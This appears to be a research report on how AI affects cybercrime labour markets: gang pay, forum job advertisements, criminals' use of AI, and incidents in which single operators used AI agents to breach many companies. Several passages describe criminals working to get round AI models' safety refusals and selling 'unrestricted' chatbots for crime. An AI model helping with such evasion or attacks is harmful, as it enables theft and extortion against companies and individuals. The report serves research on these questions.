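In the smart-contract test, attackers would have spent 94% of their takings on running the AI, so most of the gain would have gone to a lawful company that sells AI to everyone. As computing gets cheaper, attackers keep more of what they take, until others start running the same search.

Sellers of criminal services have not obviously done well either. Chainalysis estimates that brokers who sell access to hacked networks received about $14 million in 2025, roughly the same as in 2024, even though Darkweb IQ counted more offers in ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Skilled offenders have the best prospects where they can do something that AI and beginners cannot, such as gaining high-level control of a large company's network.

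When everyone has the same tools, perhaps nobody keeps the gain from using them. If ten swindlers used AI to write to all 10,000 people in the town, and the same ten residents fell for it, the swindlers would spend $10,000 on messages and take in $10,000 between them. They would make no profit, and the town would still be $10,000 poorer.

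## The criminal job market: advertisements, pay and recruitment

Much computer crime now relies on *cybercrime-as-a-service*, in which specialists sell or rent ready-made tools and services to people with little skill. A would-be extortionist can buy access to a company's network from one seller, rent ransomware from another, and pay someone else to launder the ransom. According to the security company Rapid7 (2026), online forums such as Exploit and RAMP are still the main marketplaces for stolen network access. Gangs also advertise jobs on forums like these, and some of the advertisements state the pay.

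Few people in this trade are highly skilled. Collier, Clayton and colleagues' *Cybercrime is (often) boring* describes a very small group who find flaws in software, a slightly larger group who turn them into tools, many novices who use the tools, and even more people with hardly any technical ability who resell services or run scams. Renting out tools widens the market further, because customers don't have to learn how the tools work. One satisfied customer had rented a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, to generate about $40 of cryptocurrency a day, and was planning to rent more computers and quit their regular job.

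Services also create work for skilled people. When someone leaked the code of Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, many who got it found it hard to use, so others earned money by setting it up for them. Lusthaus writes in *The Cybercrime Industry* that organisers in places such as Eastern Europe recruit from the same pool of talent as technology companies, including people with advanced degrees.

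### What Conti paid

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Conti, a ransomware gang whose internal chats a Ukrainian researcher leaked in February 2022. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 168,000 of the messages. In one, a manager known as mango lists the monthly salary budget for 81 people.

| Team | People | Monthly budget | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
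| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team (one yet to start) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Reverse engineers take software apart to learn how it works and where it is weak. The work is difficult, but mango budgeted less per person for it than for the main team.

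Krebs on Security (2022), a news site that covered the same leak, reports that most employees earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month. When Conti advertised jobs at $2,000, forum users said it was recruiting "galley slaves". Mango replied that people who brought results could earn more, and that some coders made $5,000 to $10,000.

Mango's list covers only part of the gang. At $146,294 a month, salaries over the 20 months of leaked chats would total about $2.9 million, but Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses that Conti used for salaries. Much of the difference may have gone to other teams, and some went to a few individuals. A manager called tramp received at least $1.2 million. Someone called baget, whom American and British officials later identified as a developer, received about $400,000, which an employee on $1,800 a month would need more than 18 years to earn.

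Conti also worked with *affiliates*, who broke into victims' networks and took a share of the ransom instead of a salary. In 17 payments where Gray and colleagues could see the split, Conti kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%. At 20%, an affiliate who extorted $500,000 would keep $400,000.

These top earnings matter more to the most able people than the average salary of $1,800, but it is hard to tell how much the high earners' pay depended on ability. Gray and colleagues found that the most important people in Conti were managers who supervised others and approved payments. A gang may promote people to these jobs because it trusts them or because they joined early.

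### Dull work

Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran *booters*, services that knock a website or a rival's internet connection offline for a fee. They held eleven interview sessions, then searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 forums for accounts of similar work. Booter operators spent most of their time keeping servers running, dealing with complaints, and replacing accounts that payment companies had closed. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare this to an office job and describe gangs handing tedious tasks to "lowly paid contractors".

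At first, some operators liked that the work took little effort, since they could earn money while playing video games. But they learned nothing new from it and got little respect from other hackers. One operator quit after almost a year, saying "I lost all motivation, and really didn't care anymore". Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* concludes that people leave cybercrime much more often through burnout than through the courts.

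The interviews covered only English-language booters, and running these takes less skill than breaking into a company. But work at Conti was similar in some ways. One employee's job was to check about every four hours that Microsoft's antivirus software still failed to recognise the gang's programs. Krebs on Security describes high turnover among junior staff and constant recruiting to replace them.

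Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, and argue that incentives encourage them to present quite ordinary events this way. A programmer who knows cybercrime only from such descriptions may find the work less attractive than expected.

Collier and colleagues found that booter operators had generally not automated their routine work because they lacked the technical skill. If AI agents take over server maintenance and complaints, a booter will need fewer people, but those who remain will have one less reason to quit.

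### How gangs hire

Gangs screen applicants much as companies do. *Come to the dark side*, a study by the security company Kaspersky, describes an advertisement for someone to disguise malicious programs from antivirus software. Applicants first had to disguise a test file, then a real one well enough that it stayed undetected for 24 hours. Those who succeeded got a two-week trial at $40 a file, and those who did well in it got a full-time job at $800 to $1,500 a week. Other advertisements offered paid holidays and sick leave, or asked for people without drug or alcohol addictions.

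Conti also recruited on ordinary Russian job sites such as HeadHunter, and did not always tell applicants what the work was. A recruiter might say the company tested the security of large clients. Some employees didn't know their employer's name and wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency. Once employees learned the truth, the gang might offer them salaries far above the local average to stay, according to Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns*.

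If these employees chose crime over legal work at all, they did so after taking the job, when leaving meant giving up a salary they already had. Someone with strong scruples about answering a ransomware gang's advertisement might find it easier to keep working for one. Counts of forum advertisements also miss this kind of hiring.

### Two counts of job advertisements

In the first of its two studies of forum advertisements, Kaspersky collected about 200,000 posts about jobs of any kind from 155 forums between January 2020 and June 2022. It then searched for IT jobs and analysed 867 posts, of which 638 offered work and 229 sought it. Developers accounted for 61% of these posts. Kaspersky took its pay figures from the roughly 160 advertisements that stated a salary, leaving out some that looked fraudulent, such as an offer of up to $100,000 a month for "fully legal" hacking.

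The second study covers 2,225 posts from January 2023 to June 2025. In the table, pay is in dollars per month.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 – June 2022 | January 2023 – June 2025 |
| Job posts | about 200,000 | 2,225 |
| Share from job seekers | 17% | 55% |
| Developers | $2,000 (median) | $2,000 (average) |
| Penetration testers | $2,500 (median) | $4,000 (average) |
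| Reverse engineers | $4,000 (median) | over $5,000 (average) |

Penetration testers break into networks, legally for companies or illegally for gangs. Their pay and that of reverse engineers seem to have risen while developers' pay stayed flat, as one would expect if AI had made ordinary coding easier and left rarer skills in demand. But the apparent rise may come from the switch from medians to averages, because a few very high salaries can raise an average without affecting a median. Actual pay can also be lower than advertised. Conti's reverse engineers cost the gang $1,459 each, about a third of the median advertised for such work in the same period.

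The number of posts in the second study doubled between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and was at the same level a year later. The median age was 24 among job seekers who gave their age, which may not be typical of all job seekers. Among job seekers overall, 69% named no preferred field, which Kaspersky takes to mean that they would do any paid work, from programming to running scams.

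### Did AI layoffs cause the increase?

Kaspersky attributes the large share of job seekers to layoffs and an influx of young people. Some news coverage, such as the Khaleej Times article *AI layoffs drive technology workers to dark web jobs*, named AI as the cause.

The timing fits this explanation poorly. The number of posts had already doubled by early 2024, when AI could write short pieces of code but could not do much of a programmer's job unaided. Over the next year AI became much better at programming, but the number of posts did not rise. The technology industry's layoffs after the pandemic are a more plausible cause. The data end in June 2025, so they can't show whether the much more capable coding agents of 2026 have had an effect.

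The job seekers on dark web forums don't look much like dismissed programmers. More than two-thirds named no field, whereas a programmer would probably mention programming, because it pays better than most of the work on offer. Many of the job seekers were teenagers, often already familiar with fraud. Kaspersky's *Inside the dark web job market*, published on Securelist, reports that job seekers increasingly mention earlier work in the shadow economy, which means many were not newcomers. It forecasts that layoffs will bring in older and better-qualified people.

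Kaspersky must have selected posts differently for its two studies, so the shares of posts written by job seekers, 17% in the first and 55% in the second, are not comparable. Both studies cover 30 months, but the second has 99% fewer posts in total, and the number by job seekers falls from about 34,000 to about 1,200. The criminal job market is very unlikely to have shrunk that much. The selection of posts affects the share even within the first study, where job seekers wrote 17% of all posts but 26% of those about IT.

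The forums also change. *SoK*, a review by Marjanov and Hutchings of research on markets for stolen data, found that the markets were closing sooner and that a typical study covered only a small part of a market's life. A new forum can become popular, or an old one can ban certain advertisements. Exploit and XSS, another large forum, banned ransomware advertisements in May 2021 after an attack on an American fuel pipeline, and recruiters moved to other forums and private messages. A ban like this raises the share of posts from job seekers even if no one new is looking for work.

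The pandemic provides better evidence that people turn to these forums when they lose income. In the first study, posts peaked in March 2020 at 6% of the 30-month total, nearly twice the monthly average. One man wrote that he was in quarantine without cash and ready to cooperate. This is consistent with the Brazilian finding that lack of money explains much of the crime that follows a layoff. But employers' advertisements peaked in the same month, and people stuck at home had more time for forums.

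### Another count, with a different trend

ReliaQuest's *Cybercrime Is Hiring* (2025) also found that job posts on forums including Exploit and RAMP roughly doubled from 2023 to 2024. By July 2025, the year's posts already equalled the total for 2024. At that pace, the full year would end about 70% higher, whereas Kaspersky found no growth between early 2024 and early 2025. ReliaQuest looked at forums that specialise in breaking into companies, where job posts could grow even if the market elsewhere was flat. But it analysed only hundreds of posts, so a few active recruiters could account for much of the difference.

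ReliaQuest's figures on particular skills are more informative because they separate people offering a skill from people seeking it. Between 2023 and 2025, twice as many people advertised skills in attacking Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls who can log in to what on a company's network. Over the same period, recruitment for those skills fell by 60%. If these figures are right, more people who can do this work are competing for fewer jobs, and their pay should fall.

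By contrast, demand rose for English-speaking *social engineers*, who talk employees into giving them access. Posts mentioning this skill more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, and recruiters wrote 87% of them. AI could already write fluent English by then, so gangs apparently still needed people to do the talking. ReliaQuest expects that gangs will eventually be able to use deepfakes that translate speech in real time instead.

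AI has also created some new criminal jobs. ReliaQuest has seen gangs recruiting AI specialists since the third quarter of 2024. Cyber Daily's *Hacker help wanted* (2025) quotes a Russian-language advertisement from April 2025 for someone to train AI for penetration testing. The job required experience in machine learning, networks and several programming languages. Someone with that experience could probably find a well-paid legal job. There is no public record of whether anyone took this one.

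All of these counts measure posts, not hires. The same person may post ten times, and an advertisement may come from a swindler who wants a deposit, or from the police. But Kaspersky thinks that job seekers more often reply to advertisements than write their own, so counting forum posts could miss most of them. Both companies also sell protection against the people they are counting. Kaspersky's press release recommends that employers monitor criminal forums for former employees' résumés, a service Kaspersky sells. This gives the companies a reason to present the counts as alarming, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

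### Is criminal work better paid?

Securelist reports no significant difference between median IT pay on criminal forums and in legal jobs, without giving the legal figures it used. One post in the study, advertising a legal developer job at a large Russian bank on the same forums, allows a rough check. The job offered 125,000 roubles a month before tax, a 10% annual bonus, health insurance and a formal contract. At the study's exchange rate, that is about $1,830 a month with the bonus, or about $1,600 after Russia's 13% income tax. The median criminal developer job paid $2,000, presumably untaxed.

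The extra $400 has to make up for several disadvantages. A gang's employees can't sue for unpaid wages. The Intercept (2022) reported that in early 2022 Conti told its staff it could not afford everyone's salary and asked them to take two to three months off. Someone on $2,000 a month who is paid for only ten months of the year averages $1,667 a month. With nine months' pay, the average falls to $1,500, which is less than the bank pays after tax.

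Criminal work also carries the risk of arrest. The American government offered $10 million for information on Conti's members in 2022, and in 2023 it joined Britain in naming and sanctioning seven people from the group and its close partner Trickbot. Two were developers and one was an administrator, so the risk extends beyond the bosses. Russian members may be safe while they stay at home, but they will find it hard to work for a foreign company or travel to a country that might arrest them.

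In richer countries, salaried criminal jobs compare even less favourably with legal work. Full-time work at $2,000 a month comes to about $11.50 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in many American states. A programmer in one of those states who lost a good job to AI would earn more stacking shelves than on Conti's ordinary payroll. Jobs paid by commission are more tempting. Kaspersky found that people who launder money keep about 20% of a team's income, while those who steal and use payment card details keep about 30%. For someone with rare skills, an affiliate's 80% share of a ransom could exceed any legal salary they could get, even with long periods without income.

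Salaried criminal work therefore seems most likely to attract programmers where both legal pay and the risk of arrest are low, as in Eastern Europe after communism. Packet Storm's article compares Conti's average salary with the average Russian household income of $540 a month, but a programmer could legally earn far more than that. If AI halved programmers' legal pay while gangs still offered $2,000, the disadvantages of criminal work would be less likely to outweigh the extra pay.

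### What AI is doing to legal security jobs

People who can attack computer networks can also defend them, so the security industry is the obvious legal employer for many of the skilled people gangs want. The industry was cutting back before AI could do much of the work. ASIS International reports that in a 2024 industry survey, a quarter of security teams had layoffs and 37% had budget cuts. Respondents most often blamed their staff shortages on a lack of budget rather than a lack of talent. A year later, ISC2 (2025), a professional body, surveyed 16,029 security workers and found almost the same rates, with layoffs at 24% and budget cuts at 36%.

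AI has since begun to replace some junior staff. Barracuda, which sells security software, surveyed 2,000 managers in 16 countries in 2026. Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026) reports that 45% of the managers in Australia said their companies had replaced entry-level security workers with AI, and 33% said the same of senior roles. But worldwide, AI affected entry-level and executive jobs about equally. These figures are shares of companies, so they don't measure how many workers were replaced.

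Another survey suggests there will be fewer jobs for junior analysts. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60% of about 1,000 respondents thought their teams lacked the right skills more than they lacked people. In the same survey, 74% of teams were changing their size or roles because of AI, and cuts most often targeted the analysts who monitor networks for attacks. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of skills.

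More attacks don't necessarily mean more jobs for defenders. The Australian government's cyber agency helped with more than 1,500 incidents in 2025–26, 20% more than the year before. But at Arctic Wolf, a company that investigates security alerts for its customers, AI agents now resolve 60% of cases without human help, and people working without AI handle only 2%. The number of unfilled cybersecurity jobs is also unknown, according to Ross (2025), whose *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* lists estimates from 2.8 million to 4.8 million.

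Legal work probably remains the better choice for experienced defenders, who have skills employers want and careers to lose. A 24-year-old who has taught herself to break into networks is in a weaker position if the junior job that would have started her career no longer exists, though gangs may also have less use for a beginner.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Koreans have repeatedly used false identities to get remote IT jobs at American companies. In June 2026, the security company Nisos described another large network of such workers, apparently run by North Koreans (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts uncover another massive North Korean fake IT worker scam network*).

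This is hard to fit into a model of occupational choice. A worker who writes useful code under a false name is doing productive work, though they got the job by fraud, at least until they steal data or money from the employer. More importantly, the state decides who does the work, as it may have done for the hackers in the Binance theft, so we can learn very little from the large number of these workers about what would tempt a programmer elsewhere.

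The government can still respond to changes in what each kind of work pays. If American companies use AI instead of hiring remote junior programmers, the scheme will bring in less money. The government could then move its programmers to stealing cryptocurrency, and skilled people would shift from partly productive work to pure predation without choosing to.

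## How people in the cybercrime underground use AI and what it does to their work

Job advertisements show which skills gangs want to hire, but not what criminals do with AI or whether it saves them work. Criminals discuss both in online forums. The largest study of those discussions is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas. It uses the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive, which holds more than 100 million posts and chat discussions from the cybercrime underground.

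The title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from a Japanese science-fiction series, one person buys a set of AI agents that does the work of a gang. An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task with little supervision. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and office chores, but their trade stays organised much as before. The name comes from "vibe coding", telling an AI in plain words what a program should do and letting it write the code. In either future, a crime could take fewer people, and those who are good at directing AI would be in demand.

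### How the study worked

Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept 97,895 threads, or forum conversations, that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Many only touch on AI, because the search words included "model". Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

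The researchers drew 600 of the 3,203 threads at random, half of them after sorting the threads by topic. An AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about programming or hacking with AI. These were longer and more detailed, but they made up less than 3% of all the threads. Anyone who read only those would have concluded that the underground was full of people programming with AI. The random samples turned up far more common uses that the model had missed entirely. A security company that publishes only its most interesting finds can give the same false impression without inventing anything.

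### Why skilled users gained more than beginners

Until the end of 2025, AI helped mainly people who could already program. They used it to look up commands, track down errors and write routine code, and many of their success stories came from legal jobs or hobbies. They lost some of the time they saved to checking the AI's work. Beginners often couldn't tell when the code was wrong or explain what needed fixing. One forum member warned that without some knowledge of programming "you won't know what part of the code broke".

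Beginners also had less need of AI because they could already rent a booter or copy somebody else's scripts. Hughes and colleagues argue that a shortage of coding skill did not keep most criminal businesses small. Those businesses had more trouble running servers, managing customers and turning their takings into usable money.

From 2023, sellers offered chatbots they claimed to have built for crime. Many forum members asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these products helped beginners to learn or to build working tools. The apparent makers of one well-known product, which soon left the market, wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest in such products declined after early 2024.

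New members also come to the forums for company. They want to learn from other hackers and earn their respect, which an AI tutor can't offer. Some experienced members look down on people who rely on AI, and one warned that using it had quickly eroded his own skills.

By itself, this would raise the return to ability in crime. But Hughes and colleagues see much the same pattern in legitimate software work, and forum posts can't show whether the return rises more there or in crime.

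### Bulk fraud and other small earners

AI made the most difference to schemes that earn very little from each attempt. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles that earn advertising money, to run fake social media accounts, to write e-books and to chat with the targets of romance scams. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Some of them, such as selling dull e-books, are not predation, because nothing is stolen.

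Such schemes depended on automation long before ChatGPT, so AI fitted in easily. People still had to edit the text, look after the accounts and replace those that platforms closed.

The gains also shrank. From 2024, people who lived off advertising complained that their income was falling because many internet users asked chatbots instead of searching Google, and Google had begun to answer questions with its own AI summaries. They responded by producing even more pages, which made the competition worse. Romance scammers reported that some of their usual targets had turned to AI companions, while others had become suspicious of everyone. In one discussion of paid online intimacy, a member advised another to stress that customers were talking to a real woman, and to charge more for it. Human attention can become more valuable when AI makes it easy to imitate, but selling it takes charm rather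 than programming skill.

### What safeguards cost criminals

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with crime. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, found "compelling evidence" that these safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around the safeguards had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer may put up with that, but a business that needs thousands of answers a day has to keep paying somebody to restore the service.

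Some people pay specialists for images that ordinary AI services refuse to make, which suggests they can't easily make the images themselves. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking these specialists' prices to measure how well safeguards work.

Safeguards probably hold back beginners more than experts. If so, they reduce the amount of predation but raise the share of perpetrators who are skilled, because gangs still need someone who can get past the safeguards. But the evidence comes mainly from complaints, and people who have found a lasting way around a safeguard have good reason to keep quiet about it.

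### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The collection grew by about 11,000 threads a month, up from about 2,600 previously. AI had clearly become a more common subject, although some of the increase may come from additions to the archive.

From January, coding assistants became normal in the underground, as they did in the software industry. Most people used them for the ordinary parts of an illegal business, such as its website, rather than for the hacking itself. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the assistants, and more forum members complained about AI-written programs that had become hard to maintain. Advertisements for people with AI skills became common. Members also discussed AI agents more than before, mostly as a way to do dull administrative work and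 run fake accounts.

Few people seem to have become richer as a result. Many members reported that prices for software work were dropping and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. People would announce that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complain that they couldn't make money from it. In a typical thread about personal finances, members mentioned doing low-paid manual work to top up their income from fraud. This fits Herley and Florêncio's comparison of phishing with an open fishery.

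Forum members sell software to both honest customers and criminals, and Hughes and colleagues do not separate the two markets, so it is unclear which prices fell. Lower prices for honest work would suggest displacement, which pushes programmers toward crime, while lower prices for criminal code would suggest substitution, which pushes them away from it.

The 2026 findings are based on a much smaller close reading of 575 threads. An AI model picked 548 of them, and in the earlier sample such a model had tended to pick long discussions of programming. The update may therefore exaggerate how common AI-assisted programming had become. The complaints about money are harder to attribute to this bias, because the model was not used to search for them.

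### The conjecture about layoffs

Hughes and colleagues conjecture that mass layoffs and a weak job market could push skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this "may end up being the most important way" in which AI disrupts the cybercrime underground.

Their data show that people on the forums worry about work. Threads about AI and employment increased sharply from the middle of 2025. Late that year, a freelance web developer complained that AI had flooded the market with people posing as professionals and that he could no longer find clients. But he was already a member of the forum, and he was complaining about legitimate work and did not say he was moving into crime. The study did not follow anyone's career or count how many new members had recently lost a programming job. Talk about AI and jobs increased almost everywhere in those years, so its increase on criminal forums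 is weak evidence about who was joining them.

The other findings are mixed. A dismissed programmer would get more out of AI than a beginner could, which is a reason to expect that person's crimes to be more effective. But code was already cheap in the underground, and if its price is still falling, programmers would earn little there from their main skill. They would do better if they could also run a business or persuade people.

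Forum members with legal jobs may deserve more attention than newcomers. Many of the members who praised AI coding tools used them in such jobs. They already know the forums, the sellers and the slang, so they could move into crime more easily than a stranger. If they did so after losing their jobs, no new account would appear on any forum.

### Vetted forums and recruiters

Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge archive, so the most capable criminals may be elsewhere. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) includes forums such as Exploit, XSS and RAMP, which admit people only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers searched posts from January to July 2025 and found 12,707 threads, of which they kept 163, with 1,661 contributors. They judged that about a third of these conversations showed a high level of technical expertise.

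They concluded that even there, criminals' use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity". A small core of innovators was experimenting, and they saw more promise in fraud than in malware. Members mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 came up only once or twice. Criminals apparently put more effort into getting round safeguards, which accounted for 12.8% of the themes the researchers recorded, than into finding the best ways to use mainstream AI for crime, which accounted for 8.8%.

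This weakens but doesn't remove the objection that Hughes and colleagues found so little because they were watching amateurs. Skilled criminals may keep their best methods to themselves even on a private forum, and some of the contributors may have been undercover security analysts, who have to post regularly to keep their access.

Dupont and colleagues found some skilled people who seemed threatened by AI and others who stood to gain from it. One member argued that AI could not produce good malicious software, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". Others were selling AI skills, including a developer who claimed five years' experience. One buyer offered $120 an hour for help with choosing and setting up an AI system. At that rate, 17 hours of work would pay the typical monthly salary that gangs advertised for a developer. The offer suggests that people who understood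 AI were scarce in early 2025, though a single offer doesn't establish a market rate.

Sophos' *AI in the underground*, published in June 2026, reports more offers since January to hire or partner with specialists who can run AI for other people. Recruiters who used to look for coders and social engineers were now also advertising for prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. People who wrote malicious software and scripts by hand feared losing work.

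These two trends can coexist. Suppose a gang lets three coders go and hires one AI specialist. A researcher who counts job advertisements will see new demand for skilled people, even though the gang now employs two fewer.

Sophos gives no figures for either trend and warns that it has not checked many of the claims in these posts. For example, one forum administrator said he had used AI to improve a program for disguising malicious software. His post was almost identical to one that had appeared on the social network X a day earlier with a link to the code, so he may have added nothing to the program.

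### One operator with many agents

Incident reports from 2026 give a very different impression. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June a beginner breached 14 companies by giving only vague instructions to Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In September, *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described one operator who automated more than 100 attacks and got into 27 organisations.

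The following month, a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies within a couple of weeks, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that researchers put the cost of the campaign at about $5,000, which is less than $50 per company. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described an operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries.

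These people come much closer to the Stand-Alone Complex than anyone in the forum studies. One person can now attack on a scale that once took a team, and the June case shows that even a beginner can sometimes do it. But breaking into a website doesn't itself earn money. Each case also covers a single attacker, so it doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

The beginner in the June case made serious mistakes. Careless attackers like him are easier for investigators to study, and a skilled operator who removes the traces of an attack may never appear in a report. Beginners therefore probably make up a larger share of published cases than of all attackers who use agents.

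Other attacks were only partly automatic. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, analyses a ransomware attack in which a person carried out some parts and an AI agent carried out others by itself. Bitdefender had never investigated such a case before, so attacks of this kind were either still rare that autumn or hard to recognise.

### Why the accounts differ

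The forum studies and the incident reports describe different people at different times.

| | Latest evidence | Whom it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | July 2026 | members of open forums | misses private groups and states |
| Dupont and colleagues | July 2025 | members of 21 forums, some of them vetted | ends before most of the recent progress in AI agents |
| Sophos | spring 2026 | people who post on criminal forums | many claims are unchecked |
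| Incident reports | June to November 2026 | attackers whom investigators noticed | favours striking and careless cases |

Hughes and colleagues defend their method by arguing, reasonably, that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody on the forums would be selling the tools or teaching others to use them. Earlier innovations spread that way because most criminals needed suppliers, partners and customers. But a person who runs a dozen agents alone needs very few of them and has little reason to post anything. As AI allows more criminals to work alone, researchers will learn less from forums about how they use it. Hackers who work for a government have even less reason to ask strangers for advice.

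A lack of discussion on forums is also weak evidence that people aren't using a method. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily, and Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the method had started to work and people no longer needed to discuss it. They take the lack of discussion about agents that run criminal businesses as a sign that few people use them. Both interpretations may be correct, since people did at least discuss the articles at first.

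Timing may matter more than either of these problems. The Cambridge data stop on 10 July 2026, and security companies reported a surge in attacks that October. In a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to attacks, provide technology or sell insurance, most reported dramatic increases, many between 30% and 100% (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Experts attributed the surge to freely available AI agents. Hughes and colleagues' main advice to governments was "don't panic", but their evidence predates October.

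Not every company saw a surge. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents than in October 2025, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Sophos and Huntress, another security company, saw no increase in incidents, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Some of the companies that reported increases counted requests for help, which can rise when frightening news makes customers call sooner.

Even if attacks really doubled, there might not be many more attackers, because one newcomer using AI agents could break into as many companies as 100 hackers who each break into one a month.

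The survey has more evidence about defenders. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims of hacking, had no staff left for new cases by 29 October. That day it turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. The October surge clearly increased demand for skilled defensive work, whatever its effect on the number of skilled attackers.

### What limits a gang when break-ins are cheap

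If AI makes break-ins easy, other tasks will limit how much a gang can steal. Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue in *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, that ransomware gangs already had enough victims. They point to the gang Cl0p, which used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to compromise data from more than a thousand victims at once. Cl0p then showed signs of struggling to deal with so many.

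A similar problem appeared in October 2026. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that when an American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is one anecdote from a company that sells help to victims, but the gang was probably short of people if it put off collecting money.

An invented example shows how such a shortage affects the demand for skill. A ransomware crew has four members, who each work 160 hours a month. Each victim takes 80 hours of work, with 40 spent breaking in and 40 spent on everything else, such as sorting the stolen data, negotiating and laundering the ransom. AI cuts the break-in to two hours of human supervision. In the last column, it also cuts the other work from 40 hours to four.

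| | Before AI | AI breaks in | AI also does most of the other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per victim | 80 | 42 | 6 |
| Victims per month | 8 | 15 | 107 |
| Members' time spent on break-ins | 2 people | 0.2 people | 1.3 people |
| Members' time spent on other work | 2 people | 3.8 people | 2.7 people |

In the middle column, each break-in takes about a twentieth as much labour as before, but the crew's number of victims less than doubles because negotiation and the other tasks take as long as ever. The crew needs one-tenth as much of a hacker's time and almost twice as much of everyone else's. Fewer hackers would work in ransomware unless the number of crews rose about tenfold, but able negotiators would be in greater demand.

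In the last column, a crew of the same size spends more time on break-ins again, because it attacks 107 victims a month. But it may not find that many victims worth attacking and willing to pay. If it still attacked only eight a month, all of its work would take 48 hours, less than a third of one person's time.

Some criminals are already trying to automate the other work. In March 2026, sellers announced a marketplace for stolen company data and claimed that it used machine learning to discard useless files, according to Sophos. Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied discussed agents that could negotiate unsupervised with ransomware victims. Neither source shows that these systems work well.

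Lyne and MacColl doubt that criminals will adopt AI agents widely while their existing methods remain profitable. They discuss an attack by an agent in which a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage. They argue that most criminals copy what works and innovate only when their income falls. Ransomware gangs may be reaching that point, since fewer of their victims now pay. Losing income gives a gang reason to automate and to cut its payroll.

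## Lawsuits, lobbying and job applications: evidence from legal contests

Lawsuits are easier to study than crime because criminals hide what they do, while American federal courts keep a public record of nearly every lawsuit. Those records are some of the best evidence on how AI changes legal fights over existing wealth.

### The arithmetic of a contest

Suppose two taxi companies lobby a city for the same airport permit, worth $10,000 to whichever company gets it. In the *Tullock contest*, the standard model of such competition, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If one company lobbies for 30 hours and the other for 20, the first has a 60% chance. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) traces the model to two papers that Gordon Tullock published in 1975 and 1980.

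If the companies put in *x* and *y* hours, and an hour costs *c* dollars, the first company's expected profit is

10,000·x/(x + y) − c·x

It does best when one more hour would add exactly as much to its expected winnings as the hour costs:

10,000·y/(x + y)² = c

Two equal companies buy the same number of hours, so this becomes 10,000/(4x) = c, and each company spends c·x = $2,500. This total doesn't depend on the price of an hour. At $100 an hour, each company buys 25 hours of lobbying. If AI halves the price to $50, each buys 50 hours, still spends $2,500 and still has a 50% chance of winning.

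If only one company gets the AI, it puts in twice as many hours as its rival and wins two-thirds of the time. Each company spends about $2,222. The rival gains less from extra effort because it is likely to lose, and the leader needs less effort to stay ahead.

| Cost of an hour (first side, second side) | First side's chance of winning | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|
| $100, $100 | 50% | $2,500 |
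| $50, $50 | 50% | $2,500 |
| $50, $100 | 67% | $2,222 |
| $400, $100 | 20% | $1,600 |
| $200, $100 | 33% | $2,222 |

The last two rows are like a lawsuit in which a person without a lawyer sues a large company. When AI cuts the weaker side's costs from $400 to $200, the contest becomes more even and both sides spend more.

The formula applies only if whoever decides the contest responds to effort. If doubling one side's effort raised its odds of winning by only 41%, instead of doubling them, two equal sides would spend $1,250 each. If city officials ignored large numbers of AI-written letters, nobody would have a reason to send them.

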